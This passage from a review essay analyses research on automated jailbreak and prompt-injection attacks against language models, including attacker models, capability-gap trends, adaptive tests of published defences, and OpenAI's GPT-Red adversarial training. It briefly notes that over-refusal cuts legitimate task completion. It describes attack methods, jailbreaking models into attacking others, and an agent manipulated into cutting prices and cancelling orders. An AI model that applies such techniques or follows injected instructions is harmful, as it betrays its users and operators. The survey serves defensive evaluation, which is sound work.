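Hagendorff and colleagues describe their method as very simple and usable by people with no technical expertise. This is true of running it, since the attacker model needs only its instructions. Writing those instructions took more work, because the researchers improved them through extensive pretesting. The instructions suggest a number of persuasive approaches and ways to deal with refusals.

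The attackers were free to devise their own approaches but mostly used the ones in their instructions, and Hagendorff and colleagues saw "little additional creativity". They criticise an earlier attack, GOAT, for limiting its attacker model to predefined strategies, but their own attackers mostly relied on such strategies too. People had therefore done part of the planning beforehand, much as PAIR's success depended on the examples in its instructions. Giving the attacker only the harmful request and a general goal would better test what reasoning models can work out for themselves.

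### Whether extra machinery still helps

In *ATTCK-R*, Rahman, Rohde and colleagues (2026) found that adding machinery around a capable attacker model still helps, which suggests that reasoning has not replaced it. Their system keeps a written record of how the conversation is going, plans several messages ahead, stores lessons from earlier attacks, and can return to an earlier point when a conversation goes wrong. The attackers were Qwen-3 models of three sizes, and each of the nine targets had a safety prompt with instructions on what to refuse.

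The full system succeeded on an average of 70.6% of goals across attackers and targets, compared with 60.8% for GALA, an earlier multi-turn method. Replacing only GALA's planning component raised its success rate to 63.8%. Most of the remaining gain came from the stored lessons.

A reasoning model can plan within a conversation, but it starts each new conversation with no memory of the last. Reasoning should therefore make a separate planning component redundant, while stored lessons would remain useful however well the attacker reasons. In this experiment, planning added only three percentage points. This is only indirect evidence, though, because Rahman and colleagues did not vary how much the attacker model reasoned.

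A conversation also used about 53,000 tokens, compared with 32,000 for GALA. Most of the 53,000 were used to update the record and the plan after each reply.

A separate judge may be easier to do without. In *SEMA-Auto* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026), the attacker model also reads each reply and decides whether it has succeeded and should stop. Feng and colleagues trained it for both tasks, first on example conversations and then with reinforcement learning. It succeeded on an average of 59.6% of HarmBench goals, with one attempt per goal, against four targets that included GPT-5.4 and GPT-6 Astra. They report that this is 13.8% above the previous best method.

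SEMA, an earlier method, left out the target's replies to make training easier. Feng and colleagues now consider this a weakness, because an attacker that can't see the replies wastes turns. Their result suggests that training an attacker to use feedback has become practical, though it doesn't show how much the replies helped.

*Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* provides some evidence that an attacker model can judge its own success. When Franco ran TAP against Fable 5.1, the attacker model also scored the replies during the search, and the panel of five judges later confirmed 93.8% of the successes the attacker model had flagged. In the earlier runs, where a different model scored the replies, the panel confirmed 59.9% on Fable 5 and 54.4% on Opus 4.8. The target and the attacker model also changed between these runs, so they don't isolate the effect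 of self-scoring. The 93.8% also doesn't measure how many real successes the attacker model missed.

### Models that refuse to attack

A model capable of attacking may still refuse. The four attackers in the Hagendorff study mostly complied with their instructions, but other models often don't. In Owiredu-Ashley's preliminary tests, GPT-4 refused about 85% of requests to write attacks. Rahman and colleagues tried Llama 3.3 70B as an attacker against three small targets, and it produced usable attacks for only 16% to 21% of the goals, most of them weak. They had presented the task as red teaming, but only the Qwen-3 family complied consistently among the models they tried.

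This makes the poor result of Qwen3 235B harder to interpret. Rahman and colleagues averaged a 76% success rate with Qwen-3-8B, a much smaller model from the same family, although they used different targets and a different judge, and their attacker had far more support. Still, Qwen3 235B may have failed partly because the instructions didn't suit it, and other instructions might have changed the ranking of the four attackers.

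Refusals by the attacker can also distort measurements of the target. If the attacker model declines to write a message, the target faces one fewer attack and appears more resistant than it is. Owiredu-Ashley's fine-tuned attacker lost three of 41 rounds this way, all three against Gemini 3.1 Pro. The effect was probably small, but an attacker that refused 85% of the time would make almost any target look safe. Franco avoided the problem by using open models without safety restrictions as attackers.

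Fine-tuning an attacker to stop refusing can cause new problems. Owiredu-Ashley trained the attacker on single prompts and then used it in long conversations, where it tended to drift away from its assigned goal. He calls this "attacker drift". Like the attacker's refusals, it makes the target's defences look stronger than they are.

Models' refusal to act as attackers is clearly limited as a safeguard. *Jailbreaking to Jailbreak* (2025) reports that jailbreaking a model can overcome its reluctance to attack, and that this worked on reasoning models such as o3, o4-mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 3.7. People can also use open models that already comply or retrain ones that don't. Refusals by the best commercial models may still force some attackers to use weaker ones. But they also hinder defenders, so Rahman and colleagues want researchers to have controlled access to systems built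 for red teaming, rather than depend on whichever public models cooperate.

### The "alignment regression" claim

Hagendorff and colleagues conclude from their results that as reasoning models become more capable, they also get better at making other models break their safety rules, a trend they call "alignment regression". Each new generation could therefore weaken the protection of earlier models and make deployed models as a whole less safe.

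The argument assumes that current reasoning models can jailbreak other models with little help. The study supports this well for three of its four attackers. Even the lowest possible share of successful conversations, 10%, is far above the success rate of direct requests.

It also assumes that this ability comes from reasoning and grows as reasoning improves. The study doesn't test either assumption. It includes no attacker without reasoning, and its four attackers can't establish a trend because they come from four developers and differ in safety training and willingness to attack. DeepSeek-R1 may have beaten Qwen3 235B because it reasons better, follows instructions more faithfully or was less inclined to side with the target.

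For safety to get worse overall, attackers must also improve faster than targets. The results by target don't show newer models falling behind. Claude 4 Sonnet (2025) resisted attacks best, but Llama 3.1 70B (2024) resisted them better than Gemini 2.5 Flash (2025). A model's training seems to have mattered more than its age.

Reasoning can also protect a target, so better reasoning doesn't necessarily favour attackers. Cisco found that the success rate of multi-turn attacks on Grok 4.1 Fast was 44.83 percentage points lower with reasoning switched on and the rest of the test unchanged. *Jailbreak-Zero* succeeded on 14% of HarmBench goals against GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, 23% with low reasoning and none with medium reasoning. The rise from minimal to low shows that a little more reasoning doesn't always help the target.

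Success rates against the newest targets vary widely. Cisco's multi-turn success rates ranged from 7.89% to 88.30% across the 15 commercial models. Rahman and colleagues succeeded on about 60% of goals against GPT-5.5 even with the added safety prompt, and Feng and colleagues averaged about the same across their four targets. In Franco's study, TAP's success rates against Anthropic's models were all below 9%. Some recent models therefore remain vulnerable, but the studies use different attackers, goals and judges, so we can't tell from these rates whether models are becoming harder or easier to jailbreak.

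The study did not find that newer models are less aligned than older ones, so "regression" is too strong if it means that. A narrower claim is more convincing. A model's safety training stays fixed after release unless its developer updates it, while the attackers available to the public keep changing. A model that resisted every attacker at release could therefore become easy to jailbreak a year later. Open models are most exposed, because people can keep running old copies that developers cannot update.

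## Whether stronger models make better attackers

An old model becomes easier to jailbreak over time only if newer models are better attackers. The Hagendorff study had only four attackers, too few to show such a trend. In *Capability-Based Scaling Laws for LLM Red-Teaming*, Panfilov and colleagues (2025) looked for one across more than 600 pairs of attacker and target. The version published at ICLR 2026 has "trends" in its title instead of "laws", which suits the results better.

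### The capability gap

Panfilov and colleagues relate attack success to the capability gap, or how far the attacker's general ability exceeds the target's. They measure ability by the score on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam covering 14 subjects, from law to physics. The researchers first fine-tuned open models so that these would no longer refuse to attack. The attackers then used PAIR and Crescendo on harmful requests from HarmBench.

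If $c_A$ is the attacker's exam score and $c_T$ the target's, the gap is

$$\delta = \mathrm{logit}(c_A) - \mathrm{logit}(c_T), \qquad \mathrm{logit}(x) = \ln\frac{x}{1-x}$$

The logit gives more weight to changes near 0% and 100%. Raising accuracy from 50% to 60% adds 0.41, while raising it from 90% to 95%, which halves the number of wrong answers, adds 0.75.

Panfilov and colleagues report that more capable models were better attackers, and that success dropped sharply once the target was more capable than the attacker. Success also correlated with the attacker's scores on the exam's social science subjects, which the researchers connect with the ability to persuade and manipulate.

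### Reading the curve

For each target, they fitted a straight line between the gap and the logit of the attack success rate. The median line is

$$\mathrm{logit}(\mathrm{ASR}) = 1.73\,\delta - 0.79$$

In ordinary percentages, this is an S-shaped curve. At a gap of zero, the attacker succeeds on about 31% of goals. For a target that scores 80% on the exam, the line gives these predictions:

| Attacker's exam score | Gap | Predicted success rate |
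|---|---|---|
| 60% | −0.98 | 8% |
| 70% | −0.54 | 15% |
| 80% | 0 | 31% |
| 90% | 0.81 | 65% |

An attacker would need to score about 86% to succeed on half of the goals. The curve is steepest at that point, where the attacker still scores higher than the target. The "sharp drop" is part of a smooth decline that starts before the two models are equal and continues past that point without a sudden change.

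The median also hides differences between targets. Among the newer ones, the fit was weakest for o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

### The forecast about people

Panfilov and colleagues conclude that attackers whose ability doesn't grow, such as people, may become ineffective against future models. Their forecast assigns people an exam score of 89.8%. On its median line, a person would succeed on 64% of goals against a target that scores 80% on the exam, 30% against one that scores 90%, and 11% against one that scores 95%.

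The same reasoning applies to anyone who tests a strong model with a weak one. If it is right, a weak attacker's failure is poor evidence of safety, because a stronger attacker might succeed. Developers would need attackers about as capable as the models they are testing.

The human score is the least reliable number in this forecast. Nobody is an expert in all 14 subjects, and a person who was might still be bad at jailbreaking. People also work in teams, copy each other's successes and use AI models as tools, so their ability as attackers isn't fixed. A line fitted to language models may not apply to people.

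### Whether exam scores measure attack skill

Exams in psychology or economics don't test persuasion directly. Models that do well in one subject also tend to do well in others, so the social science scores may partly reflect general ability.

AISI has tested how well models persuade people in conversations about political issues. Larger models changed people's minds more, but training a model specifically to persuade had a bigger effect than making it larger. With that training, small open models could rival much larger ones. This suggests that a general capability test could badly underrate a model trained specifically to jailbreak others, although persuading people is a different task from jailbreaking a chatbot.

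In *GPT-Red*, Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026) at OpenAI trained a specialised attacker on a large scale while a varied group of other models learned to resist it. They tested the attacker mainly on prompt injection rather than jailbreaks. With the same number of queries to the target, GPT-Red succeeded more often than GPT-5.5, and it found more working attacks than human red-teamers had. Its advantage came from practice at attacking, which exam-style benchmarks don't measure.

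The same work tests feedback more fairly than the PAIR and TAP papers do. An untrained attacker model made either a series of attempts, seeing the result of each before the next, or the same number of independent attempts. It succeeded more often when it saw the results, and this advantage grew with the number of attempts. But the results could include token probabilities and judges' comments, which a strict black-box attacker doesn't get. Wallace and colleagues also used only one attacker model in this comparison, so it doesn't show whether stronger models gain more from feedback.

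### AISI's evidence on targets

AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* found little sign that more capable targets are harder to break, as they would be if the capability gap determined success. It compared models' scores on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, with their resistance to attack. The R² was 0.097, so a linear fit on GPQA scores accounts for under 10% of the variation in resistance.

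The data come from a month-long public competition in spring 2025, described in *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025). Almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts to get AI agents to break their rules, for example by disclosing another patient's medical records. They attacked 22 models in 44 scenarios and succeeded more than 62,000 times. The organisers then selected 4,700 successful attacks and ran them on 19 models, some of which hadn't been in the competition. The R² is based on the average success rate of these attacks, which measures resistance to fixed text rather than to an attacker who adapts to each model.

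An R² of 0.097 corresponds to a correlation of about 0.31. If the calculation covers all 19 models, the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly −0.17 to 0.67, so there could be no relationship or a fairly strong one. The competition paper mentions a "non-negligible negative correlation" between capability and vulnerability but discounts it because some models don't fit. For example, o3-mini and o4-mini had similar capabilities but differed substantially in robustness. Davies, who works on jailbreaks at AISI, called GPQA a flawed measure of capability in the December 2025 talk *State of Jailbreaks* and said that more capable models tended to do a bit better.

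AISI's records of how long its experts take to break a system are more convincing. The time needed to find a universal jailbreak for biological misuse rose 40-fold, from ten minutes on the first model to more than seven hours on the second. AISI attributes the improvement to extra safety training, real-time monitoring and a greater effort to find and fix jailbreaks. Davies calls time "a pretty rough metric", and this comparison somewhat exaggerates the difference, because the experts broke the first model with a publicly known attack but had to invent a new one for the second.

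Davies also reports that one model took about five hours to jailbreak for biological misuse but around ten minutes for other kinds of harm. The model's general ability was the same in both cases, so it can't explain this thirtyfold difference. The developer had concentrated its defences on biology. Jailbreak times also varied across recent models from different developers, from about 30 minutes to about five hours.

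### How both findings can hold

Panfilov and colleagues mainly show what happens when the attacker changes, while AISI shows what happens when the target changes. The line for a single target $T$ can be written as

$$\mathrm{logit}(\mathrm{ASR}) = k_T\,[\mathrm{logit}(c_A) - \mathrm{logit}(c_T)] + b_T$$

where $k_T$ is its slope and $b_T$ sets the success rate at a gap of zero. The target's own score $c_T$ is the same in every test of that target, so its effect can't be separated from $b_T$. A good fit therefore establishes that stronger attackers do better against this target. It doesn't establish that a stronger target would resist better, which requires comparing targets.

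The formula has no separate term for safeguards, so their effect can only appear in $k_T$ and $b_T$. Suppose a developer adds a filter that cuts the success rate at a gap of zero from 31% to 5% without changing either model's capability. On the median line, for a target that scores 80%, this has the same effect as replacing an attacker that scores 80% with one that scores 54%.

With filters, the capability gap between the target and the model that monitors it also matters. AISI points out that a more capable system can be easier to attack if it understands a language or encoding that a weaker monitor doesn't. A line based only on the attacker and the target would not account for this.

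Some of the remaining disagreement may come from the range of models tested. The study by Panfilov and colleagues covers models that vary widely in size and ability, while the competition used leading models from roughly the same period. A relationship that is obvious across a wide range can be hard to see in a narrow one, especially when developers put very different amounts of work into safeguards.

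The forecast about human testers assumes that future targets will have slopes and intercepts like those of the models tested so far. AISI's results give good reason to doubt this, though they don't imply that future models will be easier to break. Human testers could become ineffective sooner than the line predicts if a developer invests heavily in safeguards, but they could still break a very capable model in minutes if its developer doesn't.

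### Attackers and targets in 2026

In the fullest recent comparison, *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, 2026) tested four Gemini models as prompt injection attackers against seven targets. In each of 100 scenarios, a group of agents running on the attacker model tried to make the target call a software tool unrelated to the user's request. Most of these calls were harmless, so the test measured whether the target followed instructions from the wrong source, regardless of whether it recognised danger. A program checked whether the target had made the exact call, which avoided the usual problems with judges. The Gemini targets had none of the external defences that normally protect them.

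The table gives the share of scenarios in which an attack succeeded within 150 attempts, calculated from the resistance rates that Kurakin and colleagues report.

| Target | Attacker: Gemini 3.6 Flash | Gemini 3.7 Flash | Gemini 3.8 Flash | Gemini 4 Argon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 83% | 87% | 89% | 97% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 21% | 18% | 30% | 69% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 24% | 23% | 27% | 66% |
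| Gemini 4 Argon | 0% | 0% | 0% | 13% |
| Kimi K3 | 91% | 91% | 93% | 95% |
| GLM-5.3 | 92% | 93% | 93% | 99% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 94% | 93% | 97% | 99% |

Gemini 4 Argon was the best attacker against every target. This supports Panfilov and colleagues' finding that more capable models are better attackers, although the three weaker attackers differed little from each other.

The capability gap explains the differences between targets much less well. Kimi K3, GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash do well on standard capability tests, yet even the weakest attacker almost always succeeded against them. In four of the table's entries, a Gemini model attacked itself, so the gap is zero. If only the gap mattered, their success rates would be about the same, but they are 83%, 18%, 27% and 13%. The big improvement in resistance between Gemini 3.6 Flash and 3.7 Flash probably came from training against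 this kind of attack, since a single version is unlikely to have added that much general ability.

Stronger attackers also seem to need less help. Kurakin and colleagues normally gave the agents a prepared collection of strategies. Without it, the success rate of Gemini 3.8 Flash against a copy of itself fell from 27% to 9%, while that of Gemini 4 Argon against the same target fell only from 66% to 65%. Argon apparently didn't need ready-made approaches, unlike the attackers in the Hagendorff study. When it started with no strategies but could save what had worked in earlier scenarios, its success rate was 95%.

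Kurakin and colleagues suggest that models that are better at hacking also tend to be better at prompt injection. Of five attackers, the strongest by far also scored highest on ExploitBench, a test of finding and exploiting software flaws. The pattern is weak among the other four. GLM-5.3 scored 54.4% on ExploitBench and Kimi K3 scored 32.2%, but they were about equally good at prompt injection.

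Jailbreak tests also show that newer targets aren't always harder to break. The one-shot persuasive rewrite that nearly matched TAP on Fable 5.1 had succeeded on only 0.42% of goals on the earlier Fable 5, according to *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026), another account of Franco's experiments. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the safety organisation FAR.AI, estimates the cost of reliably jailbreaking four leading models for help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. The costs differed more than a hundredfold. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak below an estimated $14,000 for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, while Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were far cheaper to break.

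### Human testers since the forecast

Some 2026 results look like the decline in human attackers that Panfilov and colleagues predicted. Kurakin and colleagues report that attacks people wrote for a public prompt injection competition now succeed less than 1% of the time on recent Gemini models and some Claude models. But these are old attacks sent to new models, so the figure is weak evidence of what the same people could do if they worked on the new models directly.

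AISI's experts work directly on new models, and they were still jailbreaking them in spring 2026. According to The Decoder, they took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 that worked on every harmful cyber request OpenAI had supplied. OpenAI then updated the safeguards, but AISI could not verify the final version because of a configuration problem. AISI had not published a second Trends Report by late November 2026, so there is no newer series of times to compare with the ten minutes and seven hours.

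Davies said that his team developed more sophisticated attacks each time defenders made progress. In February 2026, the UK AI Security Institute announced an automated technique for generating universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. Once experts use programs like this, their own exam scores and the time they spend at the keyboard are poor guides to how well they can attack.

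## Testing defences against attackers that adapt

Old contest attacks succeed less than 1% of the time on recent Gemini models, but that figure comes from a static test, which sends a defended system a fixed list of attacks that people or programs wrote beforehand. In an adaptive test, the attacker can adjust its attacks to the defence.

An attacker can adapt to a defence by studying how it works, or by sending attacks and seeing what happens. Machine learning researchers usually use "adaptive" for the first kind of attack, while security researchers use it for the second. *PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) therefore calls the first "defense-adaptive" and the second "iterative-adaptive". PAIR and TAP are iterative-adaptive if they run directly against a defended system, even when the attacker model knows nothing about the defence.

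### Replaying PAIR's prompts

Chao and colleagues tested PAIR against defences without letting it adapt to them. They collected prompts that had worked on undefended models and sent the same prompts to defended ones. One defence, SmoothLLM, makes randomly altered copies of a prompt (ten in this experiment) and follows the majority of the target's responses to them. The other, a perplexity filter, blocks text to which a language model assigns low probability. Chao and colleagues set its threshold just high enough to let every undisguised test request through.

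| Attack and target | No defence | SmoothLLM | Perplexity filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR on Vicuna | 88% | 39% | 81% |
| PAIR on GPT-3.5 | 51% | 10% | 17% |
| PAIR on GPT-4 | 48% | 25% | 40% |
| GCG on Vicuna | 56% | 5% | 3% |

On Vicuna, the filter removed 95% of GCG's successes but only 8% of PAIR's, presumably because GCG produces gibberish and PAIR produces ordinary sentences. Testing the filter only on GCG strings would have made it look much more effective than it was against PAIR.

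Chao and colleagues conclude that PAIR is much harder to defend against than GCG, and their test probably understates the difficulty. Each search stopped at the first prompt that worked on the undefended model, so it did not select for prompts that would survive SmoothLLM's random alterations. SmoothLLM stopped 49 of the 88 prompts that had worked on Vicuna. An attacker running PAIR against the defended model would have seen those prompts fail and revised them, which the static test did not allow.

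Let $D$ be the defended system and $\mathcal{A}$ the set of attacks that someone could run against it. As long as resending old prompts is one of those attacks,

$$\mathrm{ASR}_{\text{static}}(D) \le \max_{A \in \mathcal{A}} \mathrm{ASR}(A, D)$$

The defender wants to know the right-hand side, and the static rate is only a lower limit on it. PAIR's 39% success rate therefore proves that Vicuna remains vulnerable behind SmoothLLM. On Llama-2, SmoothLLM cut PAIR's success rate from 4% to zero, but this is little evidence that it would stop other attacks in $\mathcal{A}$. An adaptive test also gives only a lower limit, because nobody can try every attack in $\mathcal{A}$, but that limit is usually much closer to the true value.

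### Twelve published defences

In October 2025, researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other institutions reported attacks on twelve published defences in *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025). Their attack success rates were above 90% against most of the defences, whereas most of the original papers had reported rates near zero.

Three of the defences change the text the model receives. Spotlighting marks which parts of the text to trust, Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after any outside material, and RPO adds automatically optimised wording to prevent harmful answers. Circuit Breakers, StruQ and MetaSecAlign retrain the model on examples of attacks. Protect AI Detector, PromptGuard, PIGuard and Model Armor are separate filters. Data Sentinel and MELON run hidden checks that the attacker isn't supposed to know about. Nasr and colleagues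 tested RPO and Circuit Breakers on jailbreaks and the other ten on prompt injection.

Nasr and colleagues used four general classes of attack: gradient-based methods, attacker models trained by reinforcement learning, searches guided by a language model, and attacks written by people. The searches belong to the same family as PAIR and TAP. For each defence, they chose the attack they thought most likely to work rather than running every one. They also checked the successful attacks by hand to make sure they hadn't just exploited a weakness in the scoring.

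On HarmBench, reinforcement learning succeeded on 98% of goals against RPO and 100% against Circuit Breakers. It also succeeded in every case tested against StruQ and against Data Sentinel, which had missed almost no attacks in the paper that introduced it. MetaSecAlign's developers had reported that attacks succeeded 2% of the time on AgentDojo, a set of simulated office tasks for AI agents that comes with pre-written attacks. An adaptive search on the same benchmark succeeded 96% of the time.

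The search also attacked the other seven defences on AgentDojo, with up to 800 queries for each of 80 scenarios. In the next table, the static attack is a standard template from the benchmark, and the last column gives the share of legitimate tasks that the agent completed when not under attack.

| Defence | Static attack, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Adaptive search, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Adaptive search, GPT-5 Mini | Legitimate tasks completed, Gemini 2.5 Pro |
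|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 75% | 74% |
| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 47% | 75% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 21% | 95% | 69% | 73% |
| Protect AI Detector | 15% | 90% | 81% | 39% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 49% | 39% |
| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 75% | 72% |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 56% | 59% |
| MELON | 0% | 89% | 71% | 58% |

The table leaves out the static results for GPT-5 Mini because they were all 0%, even without a defence. The template had stopped working on that model. Anyone who ran the static test on GPT-5 Mini with one of these defences would have measured perfect protection and might have credited the defence.

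Nasr and colleagues write that the prompting defences make a model no more robust than it is without them. The results on Gemini 2.5 Pro fit that claim, but on GPT-5 Mini, Spotlighting cut the success rate of adaptive attacks from 75% to 47%, a difference of about 22 scenarios. They ran one search per scenario and say that results vary a lot between runs, but chance probably doesn't explain a gap that large. They expect that a bigger budget would break GPT-5 Mini too, which is plausible but untested.

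### People against the search program

Nasr and colleagues also held a contest, with $20,000 in prizes, in which more than 500 people attacked some of the same defended agents. At least one contestant succeeded in each of the 29 scenarios that both the contestants and the search program attempted, while the program succeeded in 69% of them. The contestants didn't know which defence, if any, was present.

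This comparison favours people because it sets hundreds of contestants against a single run of the program. The gap between individual participants and the program was small. Of the three participants who tried all 29 scenarios, the best succeeded on 75%, but the other two did worse than the program.

Counting a defence as broken after one success also hides how often attacks fail. Against one version of Gemini 2.5 Pro, 11.1% of the contestants' submissions succeeded without a defence and 0.4% with MELON, so an attacker facing MELON would have needed almost thirty times as many attempts for each success. The figures are noisy, though. On Gemini 2.5 Flash, the share of successful submissions rose from 9.3% to 23.8% when the organisers added PromptGuard. A filter is unlikely to help attackers, so the contestants who attempted that challenge were probably more skilled or more persistent.

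### The argument for adaptive tests

*The Attacker Moves Second* argues roughly as follows:

1. A defence is only as robust as its performance against the strongest attacker it will face.
2. Attackers choose their methods after the defence is in place, so they can tailor an attack to it.
3. Fixed lists of old attacks, and general-purpose attacks with small budgets, don't tailor anything.
4. When researchers did tailor their attacks, defences with success rates near zero mostly failed.

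It follows that a low attack success rate on a static test is poor evidence of robustness, and that people who propose a defence should try hard to break it themselves. The fourth premise is well supported for these twelve defences, which use very different techniques. Similarly, variants of simple, known attacks kept breaking image classifier defences published at leading conferences.

The first premise is a choice of standard, taken from cryptography and computer security, and a company may reasonably choose a less strict one. It may want a defence that stops careless attackers and makes attacks harder for the rest, even if an expert can get through. Nasr and colleagues accept this for filters, which they call useful but limited.

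Nasr and colleagues assume an attacker with a large computing budget and a full description of the defence, even if few real attackers have both, because they want to find out whether each defence works rather than how hard it is to break. Security researchers have assumed since the nineteenth century that the enemy knows the system, so that its safety doesn't depend on secrecy. Nasr and colleagues accept that a defence can be secure because breaking it would take more computation than anyone has, but they don't consider it secure if a cluster of ordinary processors can break it within a day.

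Their results are a better answer than this appeal to convention. When a search succeeded, the median number of queries it needed was between 13 and 110, depending on the model and the defence, so large budgets often weren't necessary. In one case, they also measured how much knowing the defence helped. Against MELON on Llama 3.3 70B, the search succeeded 76% of the time without any information about the defence and 95% of the time when the attacker model had full details of it, so most of its success came from trial and error.

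The objection is stronger when applied to what the attackers could see. The searches received the filters' confidence scores, and the reinforcement learning attacks on RPO and Circuit Breakers used the probabilities that the target assigned to harmful text. Contestants could see the agent's reasoning and tool use. A customer of a commercial chatbot would normally see none of this, so the success rates don't measure how well an attacker with strict black-box access would do.

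### Training against an automated attacker

Developers can also use adaptive attacks to improve a model. An automated attacker finds failures, the developer trains the model on them, and the attacker tries again. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes an early version of this loop for a browser agent, using an attacker model trained by reinforcement learning.

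Outside testers have acted as attackers in tests of jailbreak defences. AISI found universal jailbreaks against OpenAI's monitoring systems, both by hand and with automated attacks, and sent OpenAI more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports. Some of the reports led to product changes, and others led to further training of the classifiers.

It matters that the attacker keeps changing. Circuit Breakers, StruQ and MetaSecAlign also train on attacks, but on examples generated from set recipes, and all three failed against new ones. Research on image classifiers had already found that training gives lasting protection only if the attacker optimises its attacks against the current version of the model. Formally, the developer is looking for a defender $D$ that does as well as possible against its best attacker $A$:

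$$\min_{D}\ \max_{A}\ \Pr(A \text{ succeeds against } D)$$

If training reached a point where neither the attacker nor the defender could improve, the defender would in theory respond safely to everything the attacker could send, at least by the standard that the training rewards. But nobody can tell whether a large model has reached that point.

OpenAI's GPT-Red, announced in July 2026, is the largest published attempt at this kind of training. Wallace and colleagues started with a copy of GPT-5.5 and trained it with about as much computing power as OpenAI uses for reinforcement learning on its recent commercial models.

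In each round, a program picks a simulated task, one of several defender models, and a place where the attacker may insert text, such as a web page or an email. The attacker sends trial versions to the defender, studies the results and submits a final attack. If that attack changes something a real outsider couldn't reach, the attacker gets no reward. Otherwise, the attacker gets a reward if the attack works, and the defender gets one if it resists and still finishes the user's task. Both models then update, so each must adapt to the other's changes.

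Early experiments with a single defender often failed because the attacker settled on a narrow class of attacks. Training against many defenders made it search for the weaknesses of each. Wallace and colleagues also replayed attacks on eight models that an early version of the attacker had developed against a different model, and the attacks didn't always transfer.

OpenAI then used the finished GPT-Red to write attacks for the training of GPT-5.6, as it had done with weaker versions for earlier models.

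### What GPT-Red achieved

To test GPT-Red, Wallace and colleagues recreated scenarios from a public prompt injection contest, with GPT-5.1 as the target. According to OpenAI's announcement, GPT-Red succeeded on 84% of them and human red-teamers on 13%. The human figure seems to be an average over people's attacks, not the share of scenarios that at least one person broke, so the result may not contradict *The Attacker Moves Second*, where people beat the program. GPT-Red's lead also came partly from experimenting on the target. GPT-5.5 roughly matched the human average with a single untested attack, and did much better once it could send trial attacks. Wallace and colleagues caution that people may find kinds of attack that GPT-Red never tries.

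GPT-Red also worked outside its simulations. It was given a description of an AI agent that runs a vending machine in OpenAI's office, practised on a copy of the agent, and then attacked the real one. It got the agent to cut one item's price to 50 cents, order an expensive new item to sell at the same price, and cancel another customer's order.

GPT-5.6 Sol, a version of GPT-5.6, fails on 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct prompt injections, which come from the user. On OpenAI's hardest test of direct prompt injection, it failed one-sixth as often as the best model from four months earlier. An early version of GPT-Red discovered a class of attack that worked more than 95% of the time on GPT-5.1 but works less than 10% of the time on GPT-5.6 Sol.

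The 0.05% success rate is per attempt, so it isn't comparable with the per-goal rates in most jailbreak papers. If every attempt independently had a 0.05% chance of success, a thousand attempts would produce at least one success about 39% of the time. The 0.05% figure also measures resistance to the same attacker that supplied the training attacks, which is the one we would expect the model to resist best.

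Other tests gave worse results. Wallace and colleagues trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half of one set of GPT-Red's attacks and kept the stronger half for testing. They also excluded whole datasets and all autonomous coding tasks from training. The model resisted between just over 50% and 89% of the held-out attacks. Some of the apparent failures are labelling errors, but the gap between these figures and 99.95% suggests that the protection weakens as attacks become less like the training examples.

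GPT-5.6 resisted every human-written attack from the same public contest, except one that the grader had marked wrongly. The test was static because people had written the attacks for older models.

GPT-Red's training also included jailbreaks, but OpenAI's announcement reports results only for prompt injection, and these may not carry over to jailbreaks. A program can often check whether an agent leaked a password or deleted a file, but deciding whether an answer would help someone do harm takes a judge. An attacker model that trains against a judge for long enough may learn to exploit the judge's mistakes.

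OpenAI keeps GPT-Red for internal use so that attackers can't get the abilities OpenAI deliberately trained into it. This is a sensible precaution, since GPT-Red broke nearly every system OpenAI tried it on, up to GPT-5.5. But it also means that outsiders can't use GPT-Red to check OpenAI's figures or test other companies' models. Nasr and colleagues, by contrast, argued that withholding their own, much weaker attacks would be more dangerous than publishing them, because developers without strong public tests would keep releasing defences that only appear to work.

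### Overfitting to one attacker

An attacker that finds many failures isn't necessarily good to train against. He et al. ran two published attack programs, PISmith and RL-Hammer, on Qwen3-4B, a small open model. PISmith succeeded 68.75% of the time and RL-Hammer 33.39%. They then retrained the model separately on each program's successful attacks and tested it with three kinds of attack it hadn't seen. Under the strongest of these, the model trained against PISmith failed 47.5% of the time, compared with 27.5% for the model trained against RL-Hammer.

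Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, reports that PISmith had collected 7,132 working attacks and RL-Hammer 4,282. The final test had only 40 tasks, and the two models failed on 19 and 11 of them. The difference of eight tasks could be chance, though the same pattern appeared in three of the four set-ups that He and colleagues tried.

They attribute this to both programs finding a few strategies that worked and repeating them in different words, so thousands of examples taught the model to resist only those few. Both programs reward variety, but they measure it by wording. *PIPETTE* instead sorts successful attacks by strategy and gives the attacker an extra reward for an attack that the known strategies don't explain.

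Models trained this way held up fairly well in adaptive tests. TAP and a genetic search, each allowed hundreds of attempts per task, succeeded on between 0% and 10% of tasks across three models. These tests are much stronger than those most inventors run on their own defences, but He and colleagues chose the attacks themselves. Nasr and colleagues' results are a reason to wait for outsiders to try to break the defence.

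Commercial developers also reward variety in attacks. According to *AutoPI* (2026), the red-teaming system for Google's Gemini 4 rewards new techniques, but Google hasn't published how many different strategies it covers. Without such figures, readers can't learn much from a developer's claim to have trained on a huge number of attacks.

### Refusing legitimate requests

A model that refuses everything has an attack success rate of zero, so a success rate means little unless researchers also measure how well the system performs its normal tasks. PIGuard resisted the adaptive search on Gemini 2.5 Pro better than any other defence in the AgentDojo table, but it cut the share of legitimate tasks completed from 74% to 39%. Nasr and colleagues doubt that it would keep this advantage if tuned to block fewer harmless inputs.

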